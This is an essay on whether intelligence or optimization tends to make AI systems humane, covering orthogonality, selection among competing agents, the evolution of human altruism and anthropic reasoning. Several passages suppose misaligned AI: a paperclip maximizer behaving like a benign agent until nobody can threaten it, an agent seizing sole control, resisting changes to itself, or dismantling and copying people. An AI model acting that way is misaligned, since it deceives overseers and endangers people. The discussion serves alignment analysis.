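Ann thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet, while Ben expects rain and minds it less. Both take an umbrella, and they would agree on any other choice for which their values differed in the same proportions. Arbital's story of an alien that pays for paperclips makes the same trade-off, replacing a strange desire with a strange belief about payment. Taylor points out that smarter people would revise such beliefs, for instance about what the alien is likely to reward. Since intelligence changes beliefs, and a change in beliefs can affect choices in the same way as a change in values, she doubts values are independent of intelligence.

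She rightly considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency. It shows that an observer can't separate Ann's beliefs from her values by watching her pack, but Ann could still have separate beliefs and values in her head.

Taylor models a realistic reasoner with logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm's axioms can neither prove nor refute some statements, and its probabilities for those statements could end up at any value, which counts against diagonality. But the algorithm keeps revising those probabilities to fit its other beliefs, so they don't behave like a goal fixed from the start.

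Her most concrete argument is that an agent has to express its goal in terms of some picture of the world, and intelligence changes the picture. Here is an example from the history of physics. In the late eighteenth century, many scientists thought of heat as a fluid called caloric. Imagine an agent from that time that wants as much caloric as possible in a cylinder of gas. Later it learns that there is no such fluid. Two modern quantities each do part of caloric's old job: the energy of the gas and its entropy, which roughly measures how many arrangements of the molecules would look the same from outside. The agent can now do one of two things:

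- **Compress the gas slowly in an insulated cylinder.** The energy rises and the entropy stays the same.
- **Let the gas expand slowly against a warm bath that keeps its temperature constant.** Heat flows in and the entropy rises, but for an idealized gas the energy stays the same.

The agent will compress the gas if it takes "caloric" to mean energy, but let the gas expand if it takes the word to mean entropy. The original goal doesn't specify which meaning to use, because whoever gave it to the agent didn't know that energy and entropy were different things.

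Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for preserving a goal when an agent's understanding of the world changes, though she would change her mind if somebody found one. She suggests that paperclips seem most relevant to minds of around human intelligence and become a less natural category for smarter ones. But everyday goals often hold up better than this suggests. People kept heating their houses after physicists gave up the caloric theory of heat, and a paperclip is still a bent wire that holds paper, whatever wire turns out to be made of. The agent would have to decide some odd borderline cases, but most of its plans could stay the same.

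Humane goals have harder borderline cases than the goal of making paperclips. Suppose an agent wants to keep people alive and thinks that a person survives only if most of their matter does. Then it learns that two atoms of the same kind in the same state are physically indistinguishable. It now has to decide whether a person survives if a machine takes them apart and builds an exact copy out of other atoms. If it decides that they do, it might dismantle and copy people whenever it was convenient and still count everyone as alive.

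Taylor's argument from symmetry comes closest to showing a humane tendency. Agents that think more tend to notice similarities between things they had valued differently, and to adjust their values to match. Someone who cares about his own pain may come to see that a stranger's pain is no different. But he could also treat the two alike by caring about neither, and an agent that never cared about pain has no such concern to extend to others. The results aren't always gentle either. Taylor thinks people who have thought hard about such questions are more likely to believe that torturing one person is better than giving an enormous number of people a speck of dust in the eye.

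Her very rough guess is that intelligence and values are three degrees apart, or almost diagonal, though she admits that it is unclear what the number measures. She denies that obliqueness makes superintelligences necessarily good. In a comment, Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, argues that alignment is as important as ever as long as superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which people have or should have.

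### If competition favours intelligence for its own sake

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that selection pushes agents' goals in a definite direction. Survival, resources and greater ability begin as means to other ends, but in his view selection turns them into ends in themselves, and above all it produces agents that want to become more intelligent. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post by a writer who uses the name lumpenspace, defends a version of this view. The post accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, but denies that such agents are a plausible outcome of realistic training, competition and self-modification.

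Anthony Berglas had already made a simpler argument of this kind in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. He supposes that several superintelligences have the goal of making paperclips, and that an error removes this goal from one of them. It no longer puts resources into paperclips, so it survives better than the others and eventually replaces them. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because sooner or later the pencil will fall. He thinks the only goal left would be to exist.

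How quickly a goal disappears in this way depends on how much it slows an agent's growth. Suppose making paperclips slows growth by 1%, so that a paperclip maximizer doubles in size 99 times while its rival doubles 100 times. If they started out equal, the maximizer is now half its rival's size. A rival that grew from one kilogram to 10^53 kilograms, roughly the mass of ordinary matter in the observable universe, would double about 176 times, and the maximizer would still be about 30% of its size. A goal that slows growth only slightly may therefore survive while there is room to grow, though it might not once the two agents have to fight over what is left.

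Lumpenspace thinks the cost would be more than a few wasted resources. To conquer its rivals and still care only about paperclips, an agent must:

- learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to win;
- keep its concept of a paperclip coherent while its picture of the world changes;
- go on wanting paperclips for their own sake after learning that the goal was an accident of training;
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive;
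- defend itself against competitors that pursue general ability directly.

Any ambitious agent, including one that loves intelligence, has to learn physics and fend off rivals, so those burdens aren't specific to a narrow goal. It's also unclear why learning that a goal arose by accident should weaken it. People can learn that natural selection made them love their children and go on loving them. An agent with a narrow goal might still be at a disadvantage because it has to translate the goal into new concepts and refuse useful changes to itself, but lumpenspace doesn't estimate how large that disadvantage would be.

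The standard reply is based on instrumental convergence. A paperclip maximizer can put science and computing power first, and start making paperclips once nobody can threaten it. Until then it can behave just like an agent that values intelligence as an end. Lumpenspace grants that curiosity need not be a final goal to show up in behaviour, but doubts that such an agent would keep its motives as it reflects, learns new concepts and meets unforeseen problems. This is a prediction about future systems, and Lumpenspace says it would count against the view if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world.

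An agent with a narrow goal might also take control of everything before selection eliminated that goal, leaving no competitors to replace it. Lumpenspace calls this "the real crux" and concedes that it could happen, but answers that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully model. That is a good reason to expect the ruler to stay intelligent. But it could value intelligence purely as a means, and with no outside rivals it could use some of its resources to make paperclips. Its goal would be in danger mainly if its own parts or descendants began to compete with one another.

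It is also uncertain whether competition rewards intelligence. A commenter under the post points out that ants are enormously successful, and suggests that huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might outcompete a few very smart ones. Lumpenspace replies that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

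Even if lumpenspace is right about this, that doesn't make humane agents more likely. As lumpenspace concedes in the post, "no love for humans follows", and a real superintelligence might not care whether people survive. Berglas gives reasons to expect competition to remove kindness. Software that can copy itself doesn't need children, and so doesn't need parental love. It may also have little reason to cooperate with its peers if it can run its own mind on their hardware.

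Lumpenspace also suggests that a universe full of richer thought, understanding and beauty wouldn't necessarily be worthless just because humans were no longer at its centre. That may be a reason to mind less about losing human values, but it doesn't make AI systems any more likely to care about anyone.

### Humane goals have the most to lose

Competition of this sort could disadvantage a humane agent more than a paperclip maximizer. A paperclip maximizer can put off making paperclips for a million years and lose little. A humane agent has to use resources to feed hungry people while it is still competing, because they will die if it waits. A rival that cares about nobody can use the same resources for growth.

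This supports Christiano's view, in his comments on Arbital's article, that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news. If learning works best for goals about an agent's own sensory input, an agent could want to see smiling faces but not want people to be happy, and a photograph held in front of its camera would satisfy it. If complex goals take longer to evaluate, a humane agent will be slower than one that only has to count paperclips, because working out what is good for somebody can take a long time and require a lot of knowledge about them. And if agents that want only to spread their influence have an advantage, a humane agent has to overcome it while also spending resources on helping people.

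None of these failures need be fatal if the handicap is small, but they all push agents away from humane goals. Intelligence could push agents toward humane goals if moral realism is true and moral facts both motivate intelligent agents and favour the weak.

An argument against orthogonality can therefore be bad news for humane AI. If Land is right that the winners of every long competition value intelligence above all else, developers could build a humane superintelligence and still see it change its values or lose to its rivals. If strong orthogonality is true, such an agent could keep its values without falling behind. Anyone who hopes that intelligence will make AI systems humane has to explain why thinking would lead an agent to care about those weaker than itself, or why caring about them would help it succeed.

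## How did natural selection come to produce humans who care about others?

Caring about others helped some human ancestors leave more descendants. Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the actor feels. A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder is altruistic in this sense. Because genes for such behaviour reduce their carriers' own reproduction, they can spread only if the benefits of helping go mainly to others who carry the same genes, or come back to the helper later.

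### Relatives

According to a well-known story, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would give up his life for two siblings or eight first cousins. In 1964, W. D. Hamilton turned the idea into a general rule. A gene for helping spreads when

r × B > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses and B is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is roughly how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's version of a gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that only variation within a breeding population counts. This is why r isn't close to 1 between a person and a chimpanzee, even though they share about 95% of their genes.

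Suppose a woman gives her brother food in a bad winter, and on average she has one fewer child as a result while he raises three more. Their relatedness is 1/2, and since 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 is greater than 1, genes for this kind of sharing spread. If he is her half-brother, their relatedness is 1/4, and since 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 is less than 1, those genes decline. Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, does the same calculation for Haldane's joke. A man who dies saving two siblings has no net genetic loss, because −1 + 2 × 1/2 = 0, and he has a net gain if he also saves a cousin.

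Some animals do treat kin better. Tiger salamander larvae sometimes eat one another, and Sinervo describes an experiment in which David Pfennig raised them in tubs with full siblings, half-siblings or unrelated larvae. Cannibalism was rarest among full siblings and most common among unrelated larvae. Volker Rudolf, Mike Boots and colleagues studied Indian meal moths, whose caterpillars sometimes eat their broodmates. SciTechDaily reports that the researchers could drive the evolution of cannibalism with simple habitat changes that affected how often the caterpillars met their siblings.

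Pfennig suggested that salamander larvae that feed together pick up a common smell and treat it as a sign of kinship, which doesn't require them to calculate relatedness (r). Such cues can mislead an animal. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick because the chick is in its nest, and keeps feeding it even when the chick is bigger than the warbler.

Under Hamilton's rule, selection doesn't favor helping strangers, because their relatedness to the helper is close to zero. Even a huge benefit to them wouldn't outweigh a small loss to the helper's own reproduction. Kinship also can't explain all cooperation within human groups. In a 2011 study of 32 present-day forager societies, Kim Hill and colleagues found that most people in a camp were not close relatives.

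### Partners who meet again

In 1971, the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that unrelated animals could evolve to help each other if they took turns. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does.

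The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a tournament of repeated games. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Whether cheating it pays depends on w, the probability after each round that there will be another. Here is what a player can expect to earn against tit-for-tat:

- **Play tit-for-tat too.** Both players always cooperate, so each earns 3 per round, or 3/(1 − w) in total.
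- **Always defect.** The defector earns 5 once and then 1 per round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). This is no better than tit-for-tat if w is at least 1/2.
- **Alternate between defecting and cooperating.** The player earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − w²). This is no better than tit-for-tat if 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3.

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Alternate |
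|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 9/10 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

Axelrod and Hamilton showed that if neither of these two ways of cheating beats tit-for-tat, no other strategy does. With these payoffs, therefore, no strategy beats tit-for-tat if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds.

Tit-for-tat also has to become established. When w is 9/10, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 per game, while the defectors earn 10 against each other. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each against each other, so a small cluster of them can spread if more than one in 21 of their games is with another member of the cluster.

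Reciprocity doesn't protect people who will never meet again, or who both know that this is their last meeting. It also doesn't protect the powerless, even if they stay nearby for life. Someone who exploits a partner unable to retaliate or leave earns 5 points every round, or 50 over ten rounds, compared with 30 for cooperating.

### Choosing partners and being talked about

People can also leave a bad partner and find a better one. Suppose a pair of hunters brings back 10 kilograms of meat from each trip. A fair hunter takes 5 and a greedy one takes 7. If others invite the fair hunter on four trips a month and the greedy one on two, the fair hunter gets 20 kilograms and the greedy one gets 14. Partner choice can therefore reward generosity, as long as people can easily compare partners and switch between them. But it doesn't reward helping someone too ill or old to hunt, because nobody competes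 to be their partner.

Reputation can make it worthwhile to help a stranger, even in a one-off encounter, because others may hear of it. In a model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, natural selection favors helping if q × B > C, where q is the probability that others know how someone has behaved, B is the recipient's gain in fitness and C is the helper's loss. If the helper loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 4, people must know one another's reputations more than a quarter of the time. Reputation gives no reason to help when nobody will find out, or when the community doesn't care how people treat a slave or a dog.

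These pressures might favour real affection over pretence. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that people want partners who will stay loyal even when loyalty isn't in their interest, and that someone who feels loyalty is more convincing than someone who pretends to. Blushing and tears, for example, are hard to fake. This would explain why selection produced concern for others as an end, and not just good long-term planning. But it can't fully explain human sincerity, because successful liars also find partners. It also explains concern only for people who might be useful partners or whose treatment others notice.

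### Like meets like

Kinship is one way for helpers to meet other helpers more often than chance would bring them together. Biologists call this assortment, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose helpers make up a share p of the population. Everyone has a fraction a of their encounters with their own type, and the rest are random. A helper always pays C, and anyone who meets a helper receives B. The average payoffs are:

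Helper: aB + (1 − a)pB − C

Non-helper: (1 − a)pB

The difference is aB − C, so helpers do better when aB > C. This is Hamilton's rule with assortment in place of relatedness. In *Multilevel selection*, Goodnight (2005) similarly argues that Hamilton's r is best understood as the proportion of variation that lies between groups, which many processes besides kinship can increase.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives assortment a central place in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Genes spread locally, so neighbours tend to behave alike. Habits also spread locally, because people copy neighbours who do well. Outsiders at the edge of a cooperative village, for example, can see the cooperators prospering and imitate them. Cooperation can therefore spread within a lifetime by much the same process that spreads it over many generations.

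If assortment makes whole groups differ, groups of altruists may outcompete groups of selfish individuals. V. C. Wynne-Edwards thought that such competition between groups would lead animals to evolve limits on their own breeding. George Williams and others objected that an animal that bred freely would leave more offspring than the restrained members of its group, and that individuals reproduce much faster than groups die out.

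The strength of this objection depends on the numbers. Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* cites a simulation with groups of 25, in which altruism costs 3% of an individual's fitness and a group of altruists is twice as fit as a selfish group. When an individual dies, a newcomer from another group takes its place 20% of the time. Altruists and selfish individuals both survive under these conditions, but selfishness takes over completely if groups have 50 members or altruism costs 6%.

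Migration is especially damaging to group selection because it mixes the groups. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, evolved self-replicating computer programs in groups. One task rewarded individuals the most, but the groups that did the widest range of tasks were copied. Without migration, groups evolved to do an average of about 4.5 of the 5 tasks. When 5% of offspring went to another group, the average was 3. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* lists small group size, close relatedness and the extinction of entire groups as further conditions that help group selection, and notes that most biologists consider the combination too rare to explain much cooperation.

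### Beetles, hens and human enemies

Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, created strong group selection artificially. Every 37 days, he chose which populations of flour beetles would found the next ones. In some lines he chose populations with many adults, and in others, populations with few. Goldsby and colleagues report that after nine rounds, the lines selected for many adults averaged 178 beetles, while those selected for few averaged 20.

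Beetles in the small populations took to eating eggs and larvae, while cannibalism fell in the lines Wade selected for large populations. Although Wade also found differences in fecundity, development time and body weight, the small populations did not show the peaceful restraint that Wynne-Edwards had imagined.

Group selection can also produce gentler animals. ScienceBlog's *Evolution Is Not Just About Survival of the Fittest Individual* describes William Muir's attempt to breed hens that laid more eggs. When he bred from the best hen in each cage, he got aggressive birds that pecked their cage-mates into submission, and egg production per cage fell. When he bred all the hens from the best cages, he got docile birds, and production per cage rose by 160% within five generations. Aggression reduced a cage's output, so breeding from whole cages selected against it.

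Biologists still disagree about how much group selection happens in nature. Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Wade, reviewed the literature and found solid empirical support for selection at several levels. In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, Pinker (2012) rejects group selection as an explanation of human social life and argues that it fits the facts poorly. Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same results, since Goldsby and colleagues note that experiments like theirs can also be analysed in terms of relatedness. But even if group selection shaped human beings, it would have favoured whatever helped their groups win, and human groups often won by fighting. In a 2007 model by Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, altruism towards one's own group and hostility to outsiders evolved together, although neither could easily have spread alone.

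Human history fits this mixture. People have shown great courage for their own side while massacring the other, and chimpanzees also kill members of neighbouring groups. Infanticide is common in nature. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. Human parents in many societies have abandoned or killed newborns they felt unable to raise, and stepchildren and orphans have often fared badly.

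Selection has not removed callous people. By strict clinical measures, around 1% of adults are psychopaths, who feel little empathy or guilt. Some researchers think psychopathy persists because cheats prosper while they are rare, since they are surrounded by trusting people and can move on when they get a bad reputation. Others attribute psychopathy to harmful mutations or damaging childhoods, and the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

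Sometimes selection favours genes that harm their own carriers. Sinervo describes the t-allele, a gene variant in mice. A male with one copy passes it to 85–95% of his sperm, instead of the usual half, but a male with two copies is sterile. Without group selection, the allele should reach a frequency of about 0.70, but its actual frequency is about 0.36 because mice live in small groups, often with only two males, and a group dies out if both are sterile.

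### How genes for reproduction led to love

Hamilton's rule explains why genes for parental love spread, but a father who sits up with a sick child isn't estimating how many grandchildren this will bring him. Biologists distinguish ultimate causes, which explain why a trait evolved, from proximate ones, which explain how it works in the living animal. People who conclude from kin selection that love is really selfish are confusing the two kinds of cause.

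Genes influenced behavior by building brains that found certain things rewarding or painful. According to *Thou Art Godshatter*, these rewards had to be closely tied to what the animal was doing at the time, but only distantly to reproduction. For example, a parent enjoys a child's smile immediately, decades before any grandchildren are born. Such rewards, including one for helping siblings, evolved before human ancestors could make elaborate plans. Replacing them all with a single wish to spread one's genes would have meant redesigning the brain, which selection can't do in one step.

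These innate social drives probably include tenderness towards babies, distress at another's cries, a wish for approval and anger at cheats. Genes can't specify each person someone should love, so the drives depend on cues and learning. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2006 that many 18-month-old children would pick up something an adult stranger had dropped and couldn't reach, without praise or a reward. This suggests that helpfulness doesn't depend on moral lessons, though children with attentive parents have already learned a good deal by that age.

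Culture then shapes the drives into values. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The average offer ranged from about a quarter of the money in one society to more than half in another. Differences this large are hard to explain by genes, which suggests that people learn what counts as fair.

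Psychologists also disagree about whether the resulting concern is really for others. In a small 1981 experiment, Daniel Batson and colleagues had students watch a woman apparently receive electric shocks, then gave them the chance to take her place. Among students who could easily leave instead, about a fifth volunteered if they had been told the woman was unlike them, but about nine in ten volunteered if they had been told she was like them, which Batson expected to increase their empathy. If the students had wanted only to stop feeling upset, they could have left. Critics answer that they may have wanted to avoid guilt. Batson's later experiments made several such explanations less likely, but ruling out every hidden benefit to the helper is difficult.

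### How concern reached strangers and animals

People sometimes help strangers who will never repay them, and a few devote their lives to animals. One explanation is that this is a by-product of drives that evolved for other purposes. A distressed face moves people whether it belongs to a cousin or to a child on a charity poster, much as a warbler feeds a cuckoo chick as if it were its own. Puppies may prompt the same care because their large eyes and clumsy movements resemble a baby's. This explanation would also account for why people often give more to one child with a name and a photograph than to a million children described only by statistics.

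The by-product explanation works even if our ancestors met strangers, as long as they were unsure which ones they would meet again. Andrew Delton and colleagues used simulations to make this argument in 2011, and the payoffs of the repeated game show why it works. If the other player uses tit-for-tat and the game lasts ten rounds on average, always defecting earns 14 instead of 30, a loss of 16. Cooperating in a game that turns out to have only one round earns 3 instead of 5, a loss of 2. Starting by cooperating is therefore better if the chance that the game will continue is more than one in nine. Selection could produce people who are kind even to strangers they will probably never meet again.

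But this can't explain why concern widened so much in recent centuries, since human genes changed little in that time. Roman crowds had the same basic drives as modern people and enjoyed watching prisoners die. The British Parliament did not ban the slave trade until 1807, or cruelty to cattle until 1822. Cultural explanations include trade between strangers, religions that preach to everyone, novels and newspapers that describe distant lives, and prosperity that makes generosity easier. Henrich and colleagues found that people in societies more involved in markets tended to make higher offers, which supports the role of trade but doesn't show that markets caused the generosity. Culture has also narrowed concern. European traders shipped millions of Africans into slavery while commerce and printing were expanding.

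The philosopher Peter Singer gives reasoning a larger role. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argues that people who defend their conduct to others have to offer reasons that don't depend on who is speaking. If my pain matters because it hurts, then a stranger's pain matters too, and so does a pig's. Campaigners against slavery and cruelty used arguments of this kind. But Aristotle was a skilled reasoner and still defended slavery, and people often find reasons for what they already wanted to do.

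Research on meat-eating suggests that argument has a modest effect on behavior. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that ethicists were far more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating mammals was wrong, but not clearly less likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. In a later experiment, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer assigned more than a thousand students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Among students who discussed meat, the share of campus food purchases that contained it fell from 52% to 45%, while the other students' purchases hardly changed. The discussion persuaded some students to eat less meat, but most of them presumably already disliked the thought of animals suffering.

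## Does the human case show that optimization tends to produce humane agents?

Optimists who reason from human kindness to kind AI rarely write the argument out in full. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection is indifferent to anyone's welfare.
2. Natural selection produced human beings, who are more humane than it is.
3. So an optimization process can produce agents more humane than itself.
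4. So optimization processes tend to produce such agents.
5. So AI training will produce humane agents.

The human case shows that optimization can produce humane agents, but not that it tends to. A traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar city on a sunny day learns that the sun sometimes shines there, but the city may still have 300 days of rain a year. Even if optimization does tend to produce humane agents, AI training could be an exception, and an agent can be more humane than the process that made it without being very humane.

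*Observation*, a question on LessWrong, argued roughly that evolution had created caring agents by accident, so programming an AI to care about human welfare might not be that hard, though the author didn't know how to do it. A reader replied that evolution had also made many agents that don't care. The author agreed, and said that "possible" would have been a better word than "easy".

### More humane than a process with no values

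Natural selection has no values, so a creature that feels even a moment of pity is more humane than natural selection. A slave trader who was fond of his dog meets this standard, and so does a tyrant who once spared a prisoner out of pity.

Humans are kinder than the evolutionary process that made them, but this gives no reason to expect AI systems to be kinder than the humans who develop them. Gradient descent has no values, just as evolution has none, so an AI system could be more humane than the process that trained it and still care about people very little. It would be much more impressive for the system to be more humane than its developers.

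Under an absolute standard, an agent's humaneness depends on how it would treat others when it had power over them. *Observation* guesses that 50–95% of people could be trusted not to press a button that would kill everyone in exchange for a large personal benefit. Even 95% isn't very reassuring. If twenty people had such buttons, and each independently had a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty refused would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

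### Better odds than evolution's

Some optimists make the more careful claim that AI training will produce humane agents more often than evolution does. Suppose 1 in 100 evolved intelligent species is humane, and training produces a humane agent 10 times in 100. Training would then be ten times as likely as evolution to produce a humane agent, but it would still fail 90 times in 100.

Training could produce humane agents more often than evolution does and still usually fail, so we need to know how often evolution succeeds. If evolution succeeds 1 time in 100, training must succeed more than fifty times as often to produce humane agents more than half the time. If evolution succeeds 1 time in 4, training only has to succeed more than twice as often.

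There are reasons to think that evolution rarely produces humane agents. Boudry and Simon Friederich, in the academic version of *The Selfish Machine*, describe natural selection as ruthlessly competitive and point out that altruism evolves only under specific conditions. They think it plausible that evolved aliens would share some human vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for power. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. The lower evolution's rate is, the more easily training could exceed it while still rarely producing humane agents.

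Yudkowsky and Soares also think universal kindness is much more likely to arise in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text.

Better odds would still be useful if developers could recognise a humane agent. If they trained ten agents independently, the chance that at least one was humane would be about 10% at a success rate of 1 in 100, and about 65% at a rate of 10 in 100. They could keep the humane one and discard the rest. But if the other nine behaved just as well under testing, the developers would have to choose at random, and their chance of picking the humane one would still be 1 in 10.

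### How much can one case show?

Imagine two hypotheses about intelligent species that evolve. If humaneness is common, 50 in 100 of them are humane. If it is rare, only 1 in 100 is. Before considering human beings, you think the two hypotheses are equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the odds afterwards:

odds of common to rare = prior odds × P(evidence | common) / P(evidence | rare)

Suppose humans are a random draw from all intelligent species, and they turn out to be humane. The chance of this is 0.5 if humaneness is common and 0.01 if it is rare. If those two possibilities were equally likely to begin with, the odds that humaneness is common are now 50 to 1, or about 98%.

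So one case can be strong evidence between hypotheses this far apart, but it's much weaker between closer ones. If either 75% or 25% of intelligent species are humane, the human case favors the first hypothesis by only 3 to 1. Or suppose you start out thinking that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After one humane species, the chance that the true rate is below x is x², so there is still a 1 in 4 chance that fewer than half of intelligent species are humane.

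All of this assumes that humans are a random draw, and they may not be. LessWrong's *Observation selection effect* gives the example of a telephone poll that overestimates people's wealth because only the rich own telephones. The same bias can arise when a fact about the world affects who is around to observe it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine this problem for intelligence. Several writers had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. But even if intelligence required extraordinary luck and evolved on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilization would still find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, because the other planets would have no observers.

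Similarly, perhaps only fairly humane creatures wonder how evolution made them so kind. The table shows how this would affect the example. The first column gives how often inhumane species ask the question, relative to humane ones, and the next two give the chance that a species that asks is humane.

| How often inhumane species ask | If humaneness is common | If humaneness is rare | Odds of common to rare | Confidence in "common" |
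|---|---|---|---|---|
| As often as humane ones | 50% | 1% | 50 to 1 | 98% |
| One-tenth as often | 91% | 9% | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| One-hundredth as often | 99% | 50% | 2 to 1 | 66% |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

In the bottom row, people learn nothing from finding that they are humane. Anyone who asked would have found the same thing.

Which row is realistic depends on how closely humaneness is tied to being an observer. In a set of slides on the topic, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. Both evolved on Earth, but only intelligence is something every observer must have. Creatures without sonar can study bats, so the existence of sonar is less biased evidence of what evolution can do. Humaneness seems to fall between the two. A callous species could build computers and want to know what its machines would care about. But science and engineering depend on extensive cooperation,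 so species that reach this stage are probably better at cooperating than most. They need not be kind to the weak, since soldiers and slave-owners also cooperate with one another.

Philosophers also disagree about how to reason in such cases. The table follows the Self-Sampling Assumption, which treats you as a random draw from all observers of some kind, here those who ask the question. The rival Self-Indication Assumption treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers like you. If humaneness is common, there are fifty times as many humane species asking the question, so the odds favour its being common by 50 to 1 in every row. Shulman and Bostrom note that the Self-Indication Assumption similarly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but on almost a priori grounds that some people may find objectionable. They may not accept that a hypothesis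 gains support merely because it implies more observers like you.

### Grading humanity by human values

People also choose the standard by which they judge themselves. Yudkowsky makes this point in his dialogue about the seeming coincidence that an uncaring process produced love. A commenter on *Observation* compares picking out kindness as evolution's achievement to painting a target around a bullet hole.

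The philosophers of an intelligent species that eats its weakest young and reveres loyalty to the queen might marvel that natural selection, a process with no loyalty, had created such loyal minds. If every species finds that it has the trait it most admires, then humans would find that they are humane whether humaneness is common or rare, and this finding leaves the odds that optimization tends to produce humane agents unchanged.

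With a fixed definition of "humane" that includes caring about the weak, whether humans qualify is a question of fact. The loyal cannibals don't qualify, even though they admire themselves. But people picked this trait out of all the traits humans have because they like it. Even if humans have it, that is weak evidence that optimization tends to produce it. Similarly, if someone tosses twenty coins and reports only the ones that landed heads, his report is true but is weak evidence about whether the coins are biased.

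People may also rate themselves as more humane than they are. The post *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* claims that most people would refuse a life of maximum bliss if everyone else had to die for it. One reader objects that anyone who would accept has good reason to lie, and that people can easily think well of themselves when the choice is imaginary. Another points out that few people are vegan, and argues that although humans are fairly nice to one another, an AI that treated humans as most humans treat ants would be a disaster.

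### Other species and other societies

One way to avoid both problems is to look at species other than our own that people did not choose for their kindness. Shulman and Bostrom do this for intelligence, looking for abilities that evolved more than once in separate lineages, because a trait that evolves repeatedly is probably not a fluke.

Some other animals do help each other. In a 2011 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, rats learned to open a small container to free a trapped companion. The researchers later found that rats would also free strangers of their own strain, but would free strangers of another strain only if they had lived with a member of that strain. Bonobos sometimes share food with strangers. Humpback whales have driven off killer whales that were attacking seals, though it is hard to know whether the humpbacks cared about the seals or were reacting to a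 threat to their own calves.

Ants, by contrast, are among the most cooperative animals on Earth, yet they routinely kill ants from other colonies. *Human Values Are Contingent* uses them to suggest how intelligent aliens might cooperate very well with one another without any general goodwill. If the alien workers were closely enough related, they wouldn't need the feelings that bind unrelated humans together. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens that were good at mathematics before they formed large groups. These aliens might have calculated exactly how related they were and limited their loyalty accordingly.

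The animal evidence therefore suggests that helping members of one's own group evolves fairly often, and that caring about weak outsiders is much rarer. But the cases are not independent. Rats, bonobos and whales are all mammals, whose mothers nurse their young, and they may have inherited some of the same mechanisms for caring, so they should not be counted as three separate successes. It is also unclear what we can conclude from species that don't care about weak outsiders, since no animal besides humans can argue about how it ought to treat outsiders.

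Human societies provide more cases, because people did argue about slavery. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and that they are equal in his eyes, played a real part in ending most slavery. They suggest it may have spread partly because it gave Christians a reason to convert foreigners. They doubt that history shows people would have rejected slavery without this belief, though they would like to think so. They also say nobody knows whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without such a religion.

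This account may overstate how much universal concern depended on one religion. In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi taught that people should care about everyone impartially, and Buddhists and Jains in India extended compassion to animals. If several traditions arrived at universal concern, it isn't a fluke of European history. But all these teachers were arguing with human beings, who already had some sympathy to appeal to.

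### Are evolved values a sound standard?

The definition of humane values leaves open whether human judgements about whom to care for, and how much, are correct. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine a family of arguments that these judgements are incorrect. They borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunking arguments compare natural selection to the pill, because selection gave people values that helped their ancestors reproduce and would have done so whether or not those values were right.

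If this argument works against all human values, people can still say that humans meet the human standard of kindness, but they have no standard left by which to call humans good. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once.

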